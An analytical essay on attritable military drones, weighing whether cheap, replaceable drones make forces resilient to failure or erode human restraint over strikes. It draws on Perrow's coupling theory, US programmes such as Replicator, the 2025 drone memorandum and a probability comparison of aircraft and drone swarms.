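# Attritable Drones: Do They Loosen Coupling or Weaken Human Restraint?

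## Attritable drones, tight coupling and human restraint: the terms of the dispute

Attritable drones are uncrewed vehicles, mostly aircraft, that are cheap enough for a commander to accept losing some of them in use. The word comes from "attrition", the gradual loss of people and equipment in war. Armed forces buy them for mass, meaning numbers large enough to achieve together what a few drones could not. Their spread has led to a disagreement about safety, in which both sides base their arguments on the low price.

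Suppose a commander must watch a river crossing and destroy any enemy armour that uses it. With two costly aircraft, one crash halves the watch and a second leaves the crossing unobserved. If the commander has thirty cheap drones instead, a neighbouring drone covers a longer stretch of bank when one crashes. Supporters of the drones conclude that cheapness helps a force withstand failures, because spare, interchangeable units absorb a failure that would once have spread.

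Critics worry instead that cheap drones give the same commander fewer reasons to hesitate. A commander with only two costly aircraft thinks hard before sending one over the river, gives each a full crew, and calls it back when in doubt. With thirty cheap drones, the commander launches on weaker grounds, one operator watches several at once, and fewer strikes get a second look before impact.

Both views could be right about the same thirty drones. Whether they contradict each other depends on what "attritable", "coupling" and "restraint" mean, and the US Congress has had trouble with the first of these terms for years.

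### Attritable, expendable and exquisite

An expendable drone flies once and is not expected back, so planners treat it as a munition. The clearest case is the one-way attack drone, which carries a built-in warhead and flies into its target, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2024). An attritable drone is meant to return. The Pentagon and the Air Force have described the type as "purpose-designed and routinely reusable", yet built cheaply enough for a commander to tolerate putting it at risk. Lawmakers have called the costly, long-lived aircraft at the other end of the range "exquisite". A force owns few of these, and each loss matters.

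Price does not separate these categories well. In 2020 the Air Force suggested that an attritable aircraft might cost between $2 million and $20 million. The Army calls its Launched Effects, a family of small drones, "attritable or optionally recoverable", and in its 2025 budget it asked for 40 of them at about $501,000 each. The most expensive aircraft under the label would cost about forty times as much as the cheapest. In 2023 the House of Representatives tried to define the classes by price for one programme, the drones that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its version of the annual defence bill capped an attritable aircraft at $10 million, with an expendable class below and an exquisite class above. The Air Force opposed cost targets, and the final law left the provision out. House and Senate negotiators still complained that neither the Air Force nor the Navy had "sufficiently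 explained" its plans for aircraft on "attritable or expendable" missions, as quoted in TWZ's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Congress*.

The House Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces returned to the term "attritable" in *H.R. 8070* (2024), its part of the next year's bill. It found that the Pentagon's use of the term for drones "remains ambiguous", and it conceded that whether a drone counts as expendable or attritable depends on the situation. Weight doesn't settle the question either, since the same airframe can carry a cheap camera or an expensive sensor. The Pentagon's five official drone groups are based on weight, altitude and speed, and leave out cost and expected life. The subcommittee therefore told the Secretary of Defense to report by December 2024 how each service defined the term for each of the five groups, as a dollar cost per unit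 or a range of costs.

Two years later, "attritable" was still loosely defined. The Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces' May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800* would require a strategy for using "low-cost and attritable" drones from the two heaviest groups to carry supplies where an enemy can attack them. The strategy would have to evaluate "acceptable loss rates" and replacement speed. The section that requires it does not define "attritable", so planners would have to work out how many losses are acceptable for an undefined category of drone.

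James Giordano and John Bitterman of the National Defense University tried to fill the gap in July 2026. In *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, they observe that the term has no definition in statute, regulation or formal Pentagon policy. Theirs covers platforms, together with the equipment they carry, that engineers design to do a mission and return when possible. A commander can accept their loss "because they can be rapidly produced and replenished at combat tempo". The test moves from the price of the unit to the speed of replacement, and the authors spread it over seven levels:

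1. *Fully expendable*: one use, with no expectation of recovery.
2. *Low-value expendable*: large numbers, with loss a matter of routine.
3. *Medium expendable*: more advanced technology, for which speed of replacement matters most.
4. *Light attritable*: routine losses are tolerable, and factories can raise output quickly even under disruption.
5. *Core attritable*: losses are acceptable as long as replacements keep pace with the fighting.
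6. *Heavy attritable*: higher-value systems, whose loss is tolerable only with strong measures to limit the damage.
7. *Sovereign imperative*: national assets that a country cannot replace and cannot accept losing.

An assessor would place a system by scoring it on twelve weighted criteria (ten, according to the authors' table heading). These include materials, supply chain resilience, software update time, the risk of capture and the sensitivity of the rules of engagement. No single criterion is supposed to dominate.

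The paper places no actual drone on its scale and stresses that a platform can be highly attritable in one setting and indispensable in another. Suppose the commander with thirty drones at the river loses three a day and receives three a day, which is Level 5. If deliveries then fall to one a day, the stock shrinks by two a day and runs out in fifteen days. The price of a drone has not changed, but well before the fifteenth day the commander will be guarding the remaining drones like Level 6 equipment. Fitting one of them with a secret sensor has a similar effect at once, because the enemy might capture it. A reusable drone can just as easily move down the scale. If it takes off with a grenade and orders to crash into a truck, it is at Level 1 for that flight. Conversely, the Congressional Research Service points out that operators can sometimes recover and reuse a one-way attack drone.

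Even Giordano and Bitterman mix the categories when they estimate the cost of an attritable force using LUCAS, a one-way attack drone priced at $35,000. Their estimate still shows that a force of cheap drones can be expensive. Using up 10,000 a month costs $350 million a month, and 200,000 cost $7 billion, excluding storage, transport, training and software. Their test is also more useful than price in a dispute about failure, because a spare drone that has been ordered but not built cannot take over another drone's stretch of river.

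### What tight coupling means

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the vocabulary of coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He wanted to know why some systems have serious accidents even when everyone tries hard to prevent them. His answer rests on two properties of those systems, which he summarises in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

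In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not expect. Perrow's signs of this complexity include parts that sit close together, connections that serve several purposes, feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information. The opposite is a linear system, where one step leads to the next and a failure is easy to understand even when nobody can repair it.

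The other property is tight coupling, in which a failure in one part passes quickly to others and there is little time or spare means to stop it. Perrow took the term from mechanics, where it means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a line from the book that the essay *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces. He gives six marks by which to recognise it:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
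|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Sequence | The steps have one fixed order | People can change the order |
| Method | Only one way leads to the goal | Other ways exist |
| Slack | Little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff | Spare resources are possible |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers put in on purpose | Some are there by good luck |
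| Substitution | Limited, and planned in advance | People can use what happens to be at hand |

Three Mile Island had both properties. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

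The two properties can also occur separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. Engineers can see what is happening when part of it gives way, but they cannot keep the failure from bringing down other parts. In a university, people and departments affect each other in many unplanned ways, but the coupling is loose because a colleague can replace an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line is linear, since a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and Perrow also classifies it as loosely coupled.

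Readers of Perrow tend to remember time best of the six marks of tight coupling. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of his book on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, defines tight coupling by time alone, saying that a process must finish within a certain period once it has started. By that standard, the site classes hospitals as tightly coupled and most other health organisations as complex but not tightly coupled.

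The thirty drones give a mixed result against Perrow's full list. They clearly add substitutability, the ease with which one unit can replace another, and slack in equipment. But Perrow also counts slack in staff, and a commander who replaces two aircraft with thirty drones has not necessarily gained any operators. A drone in its final dive also leaves very little time for delay. Spares bought for the purpose help against the failures the planner had in mind, but they also weaken the supporters' case, because they are designed-in buffers, which in Perrow's table are what a tightly coupled system has to rely on.

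None of this makes accidents with drones inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but find him too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding backups. They argue that designers can also loosen the coupling itself, as they did in air traffic control. There, designers divided the sky into sectors that hardly interact, limited the points at which one controller hands an aircraft to another, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow mentions the same case in his entry, so the disagreement is about how often such redesign is practical. If Dulac and colleagues are right, it is at least reasonable to ask whether cheap drones loosen coupling. The answer depends on whether the drones, like the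 distance between aircraft, give someone time to correct an error.

Perrow adds that a single machine may be hard-wired and tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to other machines. When the year changed from 1999 to 2000, many small computer systems failed, but the failures did not spread. Thirty drones could behave the same way, with each one fragile but unable to bring down the rest, unless they share a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes many seemingly independent units fail together.

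### Restraint as three decisions

"Human restraint" is a vague phrase that covers three decisions, often made by different people at different times. A commander decides whether to launch. Someone, perhaps the same commander or a planner months earlier, decides how closely to supervise the drones in flight. In the last minutes or seconds before a strike, an operator decides whether to allow or stop it.

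Price most obviously affects the decision to launch. Giordano and Bitterman fear that the more disposable a capability looks, the more readily leaders will commit it to operations whose long-term consequences they have not thought through. They argue for this effect but do not measure it.

Supervision covers both how many drones an operator handles and what kind of control the operator has. Under one-to-many control, a single operator sets tasks and limits for several drones without flying each one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives a standard classification of the kinds of control. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops after each task and waits for a person's approval. In supervised autonomous operation, it continues unless a person intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time.

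The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a software fault makes the drones at the river mistake farm tractors for armoured vehicles, and the drones make one attack every two minutes. If each attack needs approval, an alert operator can refuse the first. If the drones attack unless someone objects, and the operator takes ten minutes to notice the pattern and halt them, they will have made five attacks. If nobody can intervene, the attacks go on until the drones run out of targets or munitions. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a person corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and the time between failure and correction. Approval can break a run of errors, but he does not treat it as a cure, since people make mistakes too.

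The decision to stop needs a hold-fire check, a point before the strike when a person, or a rule set by a person, can still prevent it. The check can be an operator with a live picture and an abort button, or an instruction in the drone's software never to attack anything on the near bank. If the radio link drops, the operator can no longer stop the strike, but the software rule still applies.

Deciding who should hold the power to stop is harder than it looks. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but that interactive complexity requires local ones, since only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He found no clear way to have both without redesigning the system and accepting lower efficiency. A drone unit under jamming faces much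 the same problem, because headquarters sees the whole map while the operator sees one flickering screen.

A low price can affect the three decisions in different ways. It makes launching easier, and it weakens supervision if it leads to more drones in the air than the operators can follow. But it can also make stopping easier, because an operator who has doubts can steer a one-way drone into an empty field and lose $35,000 rather than several million. The claim that cheap drones weaken restraint is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decision is affected.

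### Three links that can be tight or loose

Coupling needs the same care, because it always runs from one thing to another. Three such links matter for attritable drones, and each can be tight while the others are loose.

Spare drones most clearly affect the link between losing a drone and failing the mission. At the river, that link is loose as long as another drone can reach the gap, carries the same sensor and has an operator available to direct it. It tightens again if only one of the thirty carries the radio relay the others depend on. Spare drones and routes provide slack for completing the mission.

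A different kind of slack helps keep a fault from leading to an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the human commander did not mean to attack. This slack gives people a chance to stop the strike: a few seconds to look again, a second observer, a working radio, or a default of holding fire when the situation is unclear. Expensive equipment does not guarantee it. Perrow recounts a case, which Scott Snook studied in detail, in which two US fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past them once for a look before attacking. The trained pilots of these costly aircraft had a hold-fire check and used it, but it did not prevent the error. Restraint was imperfect with crewed aircraft too, and any fair comparison with cheap drones has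 to take that as its baseline.

The last link leads from an incident to retaliation. The incident may be a mistaken strike, or a drone that crashes across a border or is shot down by the other side. This link is loose when leaders have time to find out what happened and can answer with a protest or a demand for compensation. It is tight when standing orders or public anger push them to shoot back within hours. Perrow's marks fit here only by analogy, because he wrote about systems that people design, build and run, whereas two hostile governments are separate actors that choose how to respond and may choose to treat an accident as deliberate.

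The two camps usually have different links in mind. Supporters who expect a more forgiving force are considering whether the loss of a drone causes the mission to fail. Critics who warn about restraint are considering whether a fault leads to a mistaken strike, and sometimes whether that strike leads to retaliation. One night at the river, jamming might bring down six of the thirty drones without opening a gap in the watch, while a seventh hits an ambulance. A supporter could cite the six and a critic the seventh without either answering the other. The two positions conflict only when someone treats one kind of slack as the other. In this example, the twenty-three remaining drones would keep the crossing under observation but give the operator no extra time to call off the seventh.

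## How the Pentagon came to plan for losing drones

American planners took up cheap drones to counter China's advantage in numbers, and they hardly mentioned accidents in their early arguments. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told an industry conference in Washington that China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Klare (2023) reports in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the United States would respond with its own mass of platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Hicks did not propose scrapping the existing fleet, and Dougherty quotes her in *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* as saying that America "still benefits" from platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few".

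### Replicator and its promise

Hicks called the initiative Replicator, after a device in *Star Trek* that makes objects out of thin air. The official target was to field "multiple thousands" of affordable, attritable autonomous systems, in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. According to Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, Hicks also pledged that the Pentagon would learn to buy such weapons faster, in a system where more than ten years often pass between a contract and the equipment's arrival.

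Defining "attritable" was also a problem for Replicator. A month after the launch, at the initiative's first meeting of senior leaders, one of the armed services asked for a clear definition that would not conflict with its other plans for new equipment.

In a second speech, on 6 September, Hicks came close to the supporters' argument about failure. She asked her audience to imagine satellites in orbit "numbering so many that it becomes impossible to eliminate or degrade them all" (Department of Defense, *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative*, 2023). She was describing resilience without naming it, with the extra satellites providing slack for completing the mission.

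"There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she also said, as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. Her assurance means a person is accountable for a strike, but it does not commit the Pentagon to having anyone watch the drone as it attacks. Neither does the policy behind it, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as officials who updated it explain in War on the Rocks, does not require a human in the loop for tactical uses of force. At the river crossing, a commander could accept full responsibility for thirty drones without looking at any of their screens.

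Fourteen civil society groups considered the assurance irrelevant. In their letter, Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program*, they object to autonomous weapons whether or not a human is "ultimately" responsible. They add that swarms carry extra risk because nobody can predict how autonomous systems will behave in a network. Perrow would have called this interactive complexity, though the groups give no example. Hicks had said only that attritable autonomy and weapons were "not synonymous", since many of the systems would scout or carry supplies.

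### What arrived by the deadline

To buy thousands of drones in two years, Hicks had to get past the Pentagon's own checks. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history that Hicks and Sherman published in June 2026, describes a system in which many offices could each stop a programme but none could approve one alone. Agreeing on needs and choosing systems normally takes one to two years. The Replicator teams did it in about three months, partly by putting all the offices on one secure call instead of passing a memo from desk to desk. These checks guard against waste and poor equipment, and they come long before any strike. Speeding them up doesn't remove any check that could stop a strike, although a drone that nobody has tested properly is more likely to need one.

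Brett Darcey, a vice president of the drone maker Shield AI, told reporters in 2023 that it was "dangerous" to design the software for the Air Force's planned combat drone before the aircraft existed. Two years later, several of the systems chosen for Replicator had failed repeatedly in tests, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal.

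Funding was also a problem. Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, but Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. In August 2024, Hicks still said the initiative was on track to reach its goal by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense community increasing pace of innovation, Hicks says*.

On the public evidence, Replicator missed its target if one counts only drones in the hands of troops. T.S. Allen, who directed the effort until a few months before the deadline, declared success in an interview for *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), saying his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. Current and former officials also told DefenseScoop (2025) that hundreds had been delivered, which the publication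 noted was below the original goal. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough in time, and that it may have done so since.

Replicator continued past its deadline under another name. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *'It's alive'*, the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, where the work continues with a focus on larger attack drones. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a spending law of July 2025 provided between $4 billion and $8 billion to expand the kinds of systems Replicator had bought.

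Their history ends with five lessons, on goals, incentives, leadership, follow-through and communication, all about getting equipment into service. But one of Replicator's purchases is relevant to control. In November 2024 the Pentagon announced a second batch that included software for "resilient communications" and for commanding mixed groups of drones under attack. A radio link that survives jamming provides both kinds of slack, because drones can report a gap in surveillance and an operator can still call off a strike.

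### Clark's case against chasing numbers

Bryan Clark (2023), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that mass was the wrong goal. He doubted that American industry could build thousands of useful drones in two years, but he thought China's advantage in numbers was the bigger problem. He argued that China would fight close to home, has no worldwide commitments and can concentrate on US forces, so it can field targets more cheaply, and in greater numbers, than the United States can land successful shots. This means that a country competing with China on numbers alone will always be catching up.

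Clark wanted Replicator to make American forces more adaptable. He said Chinese planners study how American units fit together and prepare to strike the weak points. Drones that merely accompany crewed ships and aircraft share their predictable formations. Small, specialised drones that act as independent parts of a force would let commanders combine units in ways the enemy had not prepared for. He compared this to automating a warehouse. Companies that try to build a robot that can do everything a worker does usually fail. Others buy simple carts that bring the shelves to a worker, who picks out the items, and they rearrange the tasks when a better machine becomes available.

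In Perrow's terms, thirty identical drones add slack in equipment, while Clark's approach also adds alternative methods and sequences, which are two other features of loose coupling. Although Clark rejects the argument for sheer numbers, he gives supporters of cheap drones a better argument than Hicks did. But his approach also adds complexity, because nobody has yet seen how each new combination of drones, sensors and software can fail.

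He disagrees with the critics about supervision. In most missions, he writes, "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve it". He cites no test of this, and by performance he means completing the mission, so the claim is not evidence about mistaken strikes. He also writes that commanders can lose even expensive uncrewed vehicles "with little regret", because nobody is on board. If so, removing the crew removes part of the hesitation that critics value, even when the vehicle is expensive.

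Clark does propose one limit, which is to give complicated systems only short periods of autonomy and allow long periods only for simple ones. The longer a machine operates alone, and the more things it has to control, the more situations it will meet that its designers did not foresee. His example of a simple system is the land mine, which reacts only to contact and can last about 50 years. The example is awkward because a mine can kill a civilian even when it works as designed.

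### The July 2025 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense under President Trump, changed the rules for small drones in general rather than just buying a batch of them. He signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) on 10 July. Most of its orders concern drones of up to 55 pounds, which make up Groups 1 and 2, the lightest of the five official groups.

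In the memorandum's best-known clause, Hegseth writes that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and tells the services to count them as "consumable commodities, not durable property". Under this rule, an army need not expect to get a quadcopter back any more than a shell, and soldiers have less reason to fear a property-loss investigation. The rule also puts a reusable scout in the same class as a drone that flies into its target. Hegseth does not use the word "attritable" in the memorandum, but he promises every squad "low-cost, expendable drones" by the end of 2026.

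Other clauses move decisions down the ranks or put a time limit on them:

| Decision | Who makes it under the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Approve small drones as equipment; buy, test and train with them | Colonels, Navy captains and their equivalents, who may not delegate further |
| Test autonomous small drones that are not lethal, in controlled settings | The same officers, in coordination with the base commander |
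| Approve large purchases of US-made drones | The first general, admiral or senior civilian in the chain of command, after testing |
| Set operators' training and qualifications | The Army, Navy and Air Force departments |
| Approve the arming of a small drone | Weapons boards, which have 30 days to respond |
| Attack a target | No clause |

In the first row, Hegseth lets colonels grant "authority to operate", which in the Pentagon means approval of a piece of equipment, not permission to send drones on missions. Drones on the department's approved list already have it. A colonel at the river could now buy thirty more small drones without asking Washington, but permission to destroy the enemy's armour would still come from the same orders as before.

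The training clauses come closest to addressing supervision. Hegseth directs the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to exclude small drones from the minimum training standards that apply across the services, and he exempts them, with few exceptions, from airworthiness requirements. Each department may still set a high standard for its operators, but the departments no longer share a common minimum. Hegseth also demands much more practice, including mock battles between drone units, live fire and swarm tests. An operator with many hours in such exercises may be better at spotting an ambulance than one who passed an old course, so the changes could increase or reduce mistaken strikes.

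Hegseth wants software to change faster as well, with units updating it within hours of an automated security check and retraining the drones' models every night on the day's data. If a unit discovers one evening that its drones confuse tractors with tanks, it might have a correction by morning, provided the new version is sound.

Hegseth's tone also discourages caution. "Drone technology is advancing so rapidly, our major risk is risk-avoidance," he writes. He adds that self-imposed restrictions will not hinder lethality, and that senior officers must overcome an "instinctive risk-aversion on everything from budgeting to weaponizing and training". In context he is attacking slow purchasing, and the restrictions he lifts are on buying, testing and certifying. He keeps others, such as tight limits on parts from certain foreign suppliers and a ban on connecting the new drones to the department's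 networks. But he never tells officers that the risk of wasting money and the risk of hitting the wrong people call for different attitudes.

The memorandum does not discuss rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire and at whom, or mention Directive 3000.09. Hegseth also does not write about slack, resilience, supervision or restraint in the use of force, and "rapidly replaceable" is the closest he comes to the first two. The text therefore does not support critics who treat it as a licence to strike more freely. Their better argument is that the memorandum indirectly encourages more strikes, because it gives many more drones to people who already have permission to use them, and a commander with a large supply has more occasions to decide whether to launch.

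American plans also include much more expensive drones. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, discusses the memorandum alongside the Air Force's plan for up to 2,000 uncrewed fighters at $25 million to $30 million each. Even the lower price exceeds the $20 million maximum in the Air Force's 2020 concept of an attritable aircraft.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set numerical targets for a similar mix. Its "20-40-40" formula for the Army calls for 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable ones such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40 per cent consumables, including shells, missiles and one-way drones. The formula separates reusable from expendable equipment, whereas Hegseth's accounting rule combines them. It does not specify how many drones one soldier may supervise.

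### From thousands to hundreds of thousands

The Drone Dominance Program, which followed the memorandum, buys mainly one-way attack drones. Military operators fly the competing models in trials called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the winners. The first trial, at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the department planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second trial, at Fort Carson in Colorado, and wants over 200,000 by 2027. The Pentagon has thus ordered or planned to buy about 90,000 drones under the program, most of them one-way, whereas the program's predecessor, Replicator, aimed for a few thousand that might return.

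The drones are improving. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that operators tested at long range reached 15. Officials also described the new drones as cheaper and less dependent on foreign suppliers. These results make it more believable that there will be enough spare drones to provide slack for completing the mission. Harper's report includes no results on how reliably an operator can break off an attack.

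By mid-2026 the Pentagon had so many drone projects that Hegseth put one official in charge of most of them. He created the post on 29 June with *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has also been called since September 2025. The manager controls budgets, technical standards and purchasing for drones in the three lightest groups, for many uncrewed vessels and ground vehicles, and for the software that runs them. When the change became public in July, the Pentagon would not say whether anyone was filling the post, even temporarily, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*.

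This document should reassure a cautious reader more than the 2025 memorandum. The manager sets safety certification standards and may "halt the fielding of any system". This is a real check, though it applies to a whole type of drone, months before a strike. The manager is also responsible for delivering drones quickly, under an order which states that "speed of execution is paramount", and so will often have a reason not to halt them. Hegseth mentions resilience only in connection with supply chains. He also limits the manager's power to assign tasks to other organisations, which "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so different people still controlled the purchase and use of drones.

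Three months later, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans to bring them together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". In the American system the services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in the field. The new command would be a combatant command with "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth's defence of the idea was close to Clark's argument. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

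This matters more for restraint than the accounting rule does. A headquarters that both buys drones and fights with them can learn quickly from a mistaken strike and change the design. It also has to justify its purchases, and the obvious way is to use them. Hegseth paired the command with new career paths for robotics specialists, one of the few measures since 2023 that would add trained people as well as machines. The slack in staff that Perrow describes might grow if the services train operators as fast as factories build drones.

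The planning team, called Project Agincourt after the battle that English archers won in 1415, issued a timetable on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the mission the team approved, which includes "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange". The first phrase is about lasting through losses, and the second makes relative cost a measure of success. A drone's cost is the same whether it hits an ambulance or an empty field, so this measure doesn't distinguish between them. The quoted mission doesn't mention supervision or restraint.

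Under the timetable, the team has until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on the new careers. It must consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027, so that the command can begin work by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

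## The argument that spare, replaceable drones loosen coupling

Although the Pentagon's planners hardly mentioned accidents, their reasons for buying in bulk can support an argument about safety, which runs as follows:

1. Commanders expect to lose drones and plan for the losses.
2. The drones are interchangeable, so one can take over another's task.
3. Several routes lead to the same effect, so a force can work around a broken link.
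4. One loss therefore neither stops the mission nor forces anyone into a hurried decision.

The conclusion that the mission survives follows fairly directly from the premises. The claim about hurry needs more support, and it matters more to anyone worried about mistaken strikes.

### Who holds the premises

In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) made an early case for planning on losses. He proposed relying on "swarm resiliency" instead of the survivability of each aircraft, so that an enemy could shoot down any single drone without stopping the group. A force of many cheap drones weakens gradually as it takes losses, whereas a force that depends on one advanced, expensive aircraft suffers a "sharp loss" of strength if that aircraft is shot down. He did not think the approach would suit every task, and he recommended a mix of cheap and expensive equipment.

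The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2015), was working on common standards that would let armed forces upgrade modules and whole platforms quickly and swap them "as needed". Two years later, DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) gave a name to the wider idea of assembling a force from many simple, cheap units, as an artist assembles a picture from tiles. Dan Patt, then deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office, called the individual tiles attritable. He said that if an enemy destroyed several, the rest could "instantly respond" and still achieve the effect.

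Patt also wanted several routes to each effect. Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to attacking it a kill chain, and a break at any step stops the process. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare* describes the proposed alternative, a "kill web", which leaves other pathways open if one part breaks. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) reports that Patt's version would connect everything that can sense to everything that can decide, and from there to anything that can act.

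Suppose the commander at the river has three scouts, three control posts and three armed drones. If they are linked in three separate chains, there are three routes from scout to strike. The enemy can cut all three by knocking out the scout in one chain, the control post in another and the armed drone in the third. In a web, any scout can work with any post and any armed drone, so there are 27 routes, and eight remain after the same three losses.

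Kathleen Hicks drew on similar ideas when she launched Replicator. In her speech, excerpted in *The Replicator Project* (Laird, 2023), she said that attritable drones could serve as "resilient, distributed systems" even with poor communications or none. Operating without a radio link helps the mission, but it also means an operator cannot call the drone off.

Hicks, Scharre and DARPA don't mention Perrow in these texts, so the connection to coupling is an inference. It is based on a close match between their premises and three of Perrow's marks of loose coupling: spare resources, alternative methods and substitution.

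Spare drones fit Perrow's idea of loose coupling poorly when it comes to delay. A loosely coupled process can be delayed, but Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, gives "far greater speed of reaction" as the advantage of having many drones coordinate their movements. He adds that this coordination requires the drones to exchange a lot of information. Commanders who use their spare drones to react faster leave less time for someone to check the target.

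DARPA's planners also wanted complexity. Tom Burns, who directed the office, hoped to inflict "vast levels of complexity on an adversary". A web of 27 routes may well confuse the enemy, but the commander's own staff also have to understand it, and testers have to check 27 combinations instead of three. A false report of enemy armour can also travel along any of the open routes. The web makes the mission less likely to fail when a drone is lost, but it adds to what Perrow calls interactive complexity.

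Robbin Laird, a defence analyst, prefers a simpler arrangement in which a cluster of uncrewed boats or aircraft has one limited mission and is not built into the crewed fleet's combat systems. This is closer to the separate sectors of air traffic control, since a fault in the cluster has few ways to reach the fleet.

In 2018 interchangeability was still mostly a plan. Burns conceded that American weapons were "more like pieces of a puzzle", each engineered to fit in one place. Magnuson notes that even the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, the F-35A and the F-22, could not share data without giving up stealth. If the thirty drones at the river came from three makers with incompatible controls, the commander would have three small fleets with a few spares each.

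### Ten aircraft against thirty drones

A short calculation shows how much spares can help. Suppose ten enemy vehicles are crossing the river and the mission succeeds only if the force destroys all ten. The commander can send ten costly aircraft, each with a 90% chance of destroying one vehicle, or thirty cheap drones, each with a 50% chance.

All ten aircraft must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The drones need only ten successes in thirty attempts. On average they would achieve fifteen, and adding up the chances of every result from ten to thirty gives about 98%:

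P(at least 10 successes) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.5³⁰ ≈ 0.98, for k from 10 to 30

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones out of thirty. The force made up of less reliable machines is far more reliable as a whole.

The comparison favors the drones because it gives the commander no spare aircraft. Fourteen of the same aircraft would achieve at least ten successes about 99% of the time. Reliability therefore comes from the spares, and a low price matters because it makes them affordable. Thirty drones cost less than fourteen aircraft if each drone costs less than about 47% of the price of an aircraft. A $35,000 drone is far below that limit, although a one-way drone can be used only once, while the aircraft can usually fly again the next day.

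The result also depends heavily on each drone's assumed 50% chance of success. If that chance drops to 40%, the force gets its ten successes 82% of the time, and at 30%, only 41% of the time. Jamming can cause such a drop. In *Empowering the Edge*, the retired generals Hinote and Ryan describe how Russian forces cut the links between Ukrainian drones and their operators, which helped to thwart Ukraine's plans for its 2023 counter-offensive. Hinote and Ryan note that better-protected links would help but add cost and weight, which makes them less practical for the cheapest drones. A planner with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more drones and drones that are harder to jam.

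These figures assume that failures are independent, meaning that the loss of one drone does not make the loss of another more likely. If instead one software fault or one jammer determines whether all thirty survive or are lost together, the force has the same 50% chance as a single drone.

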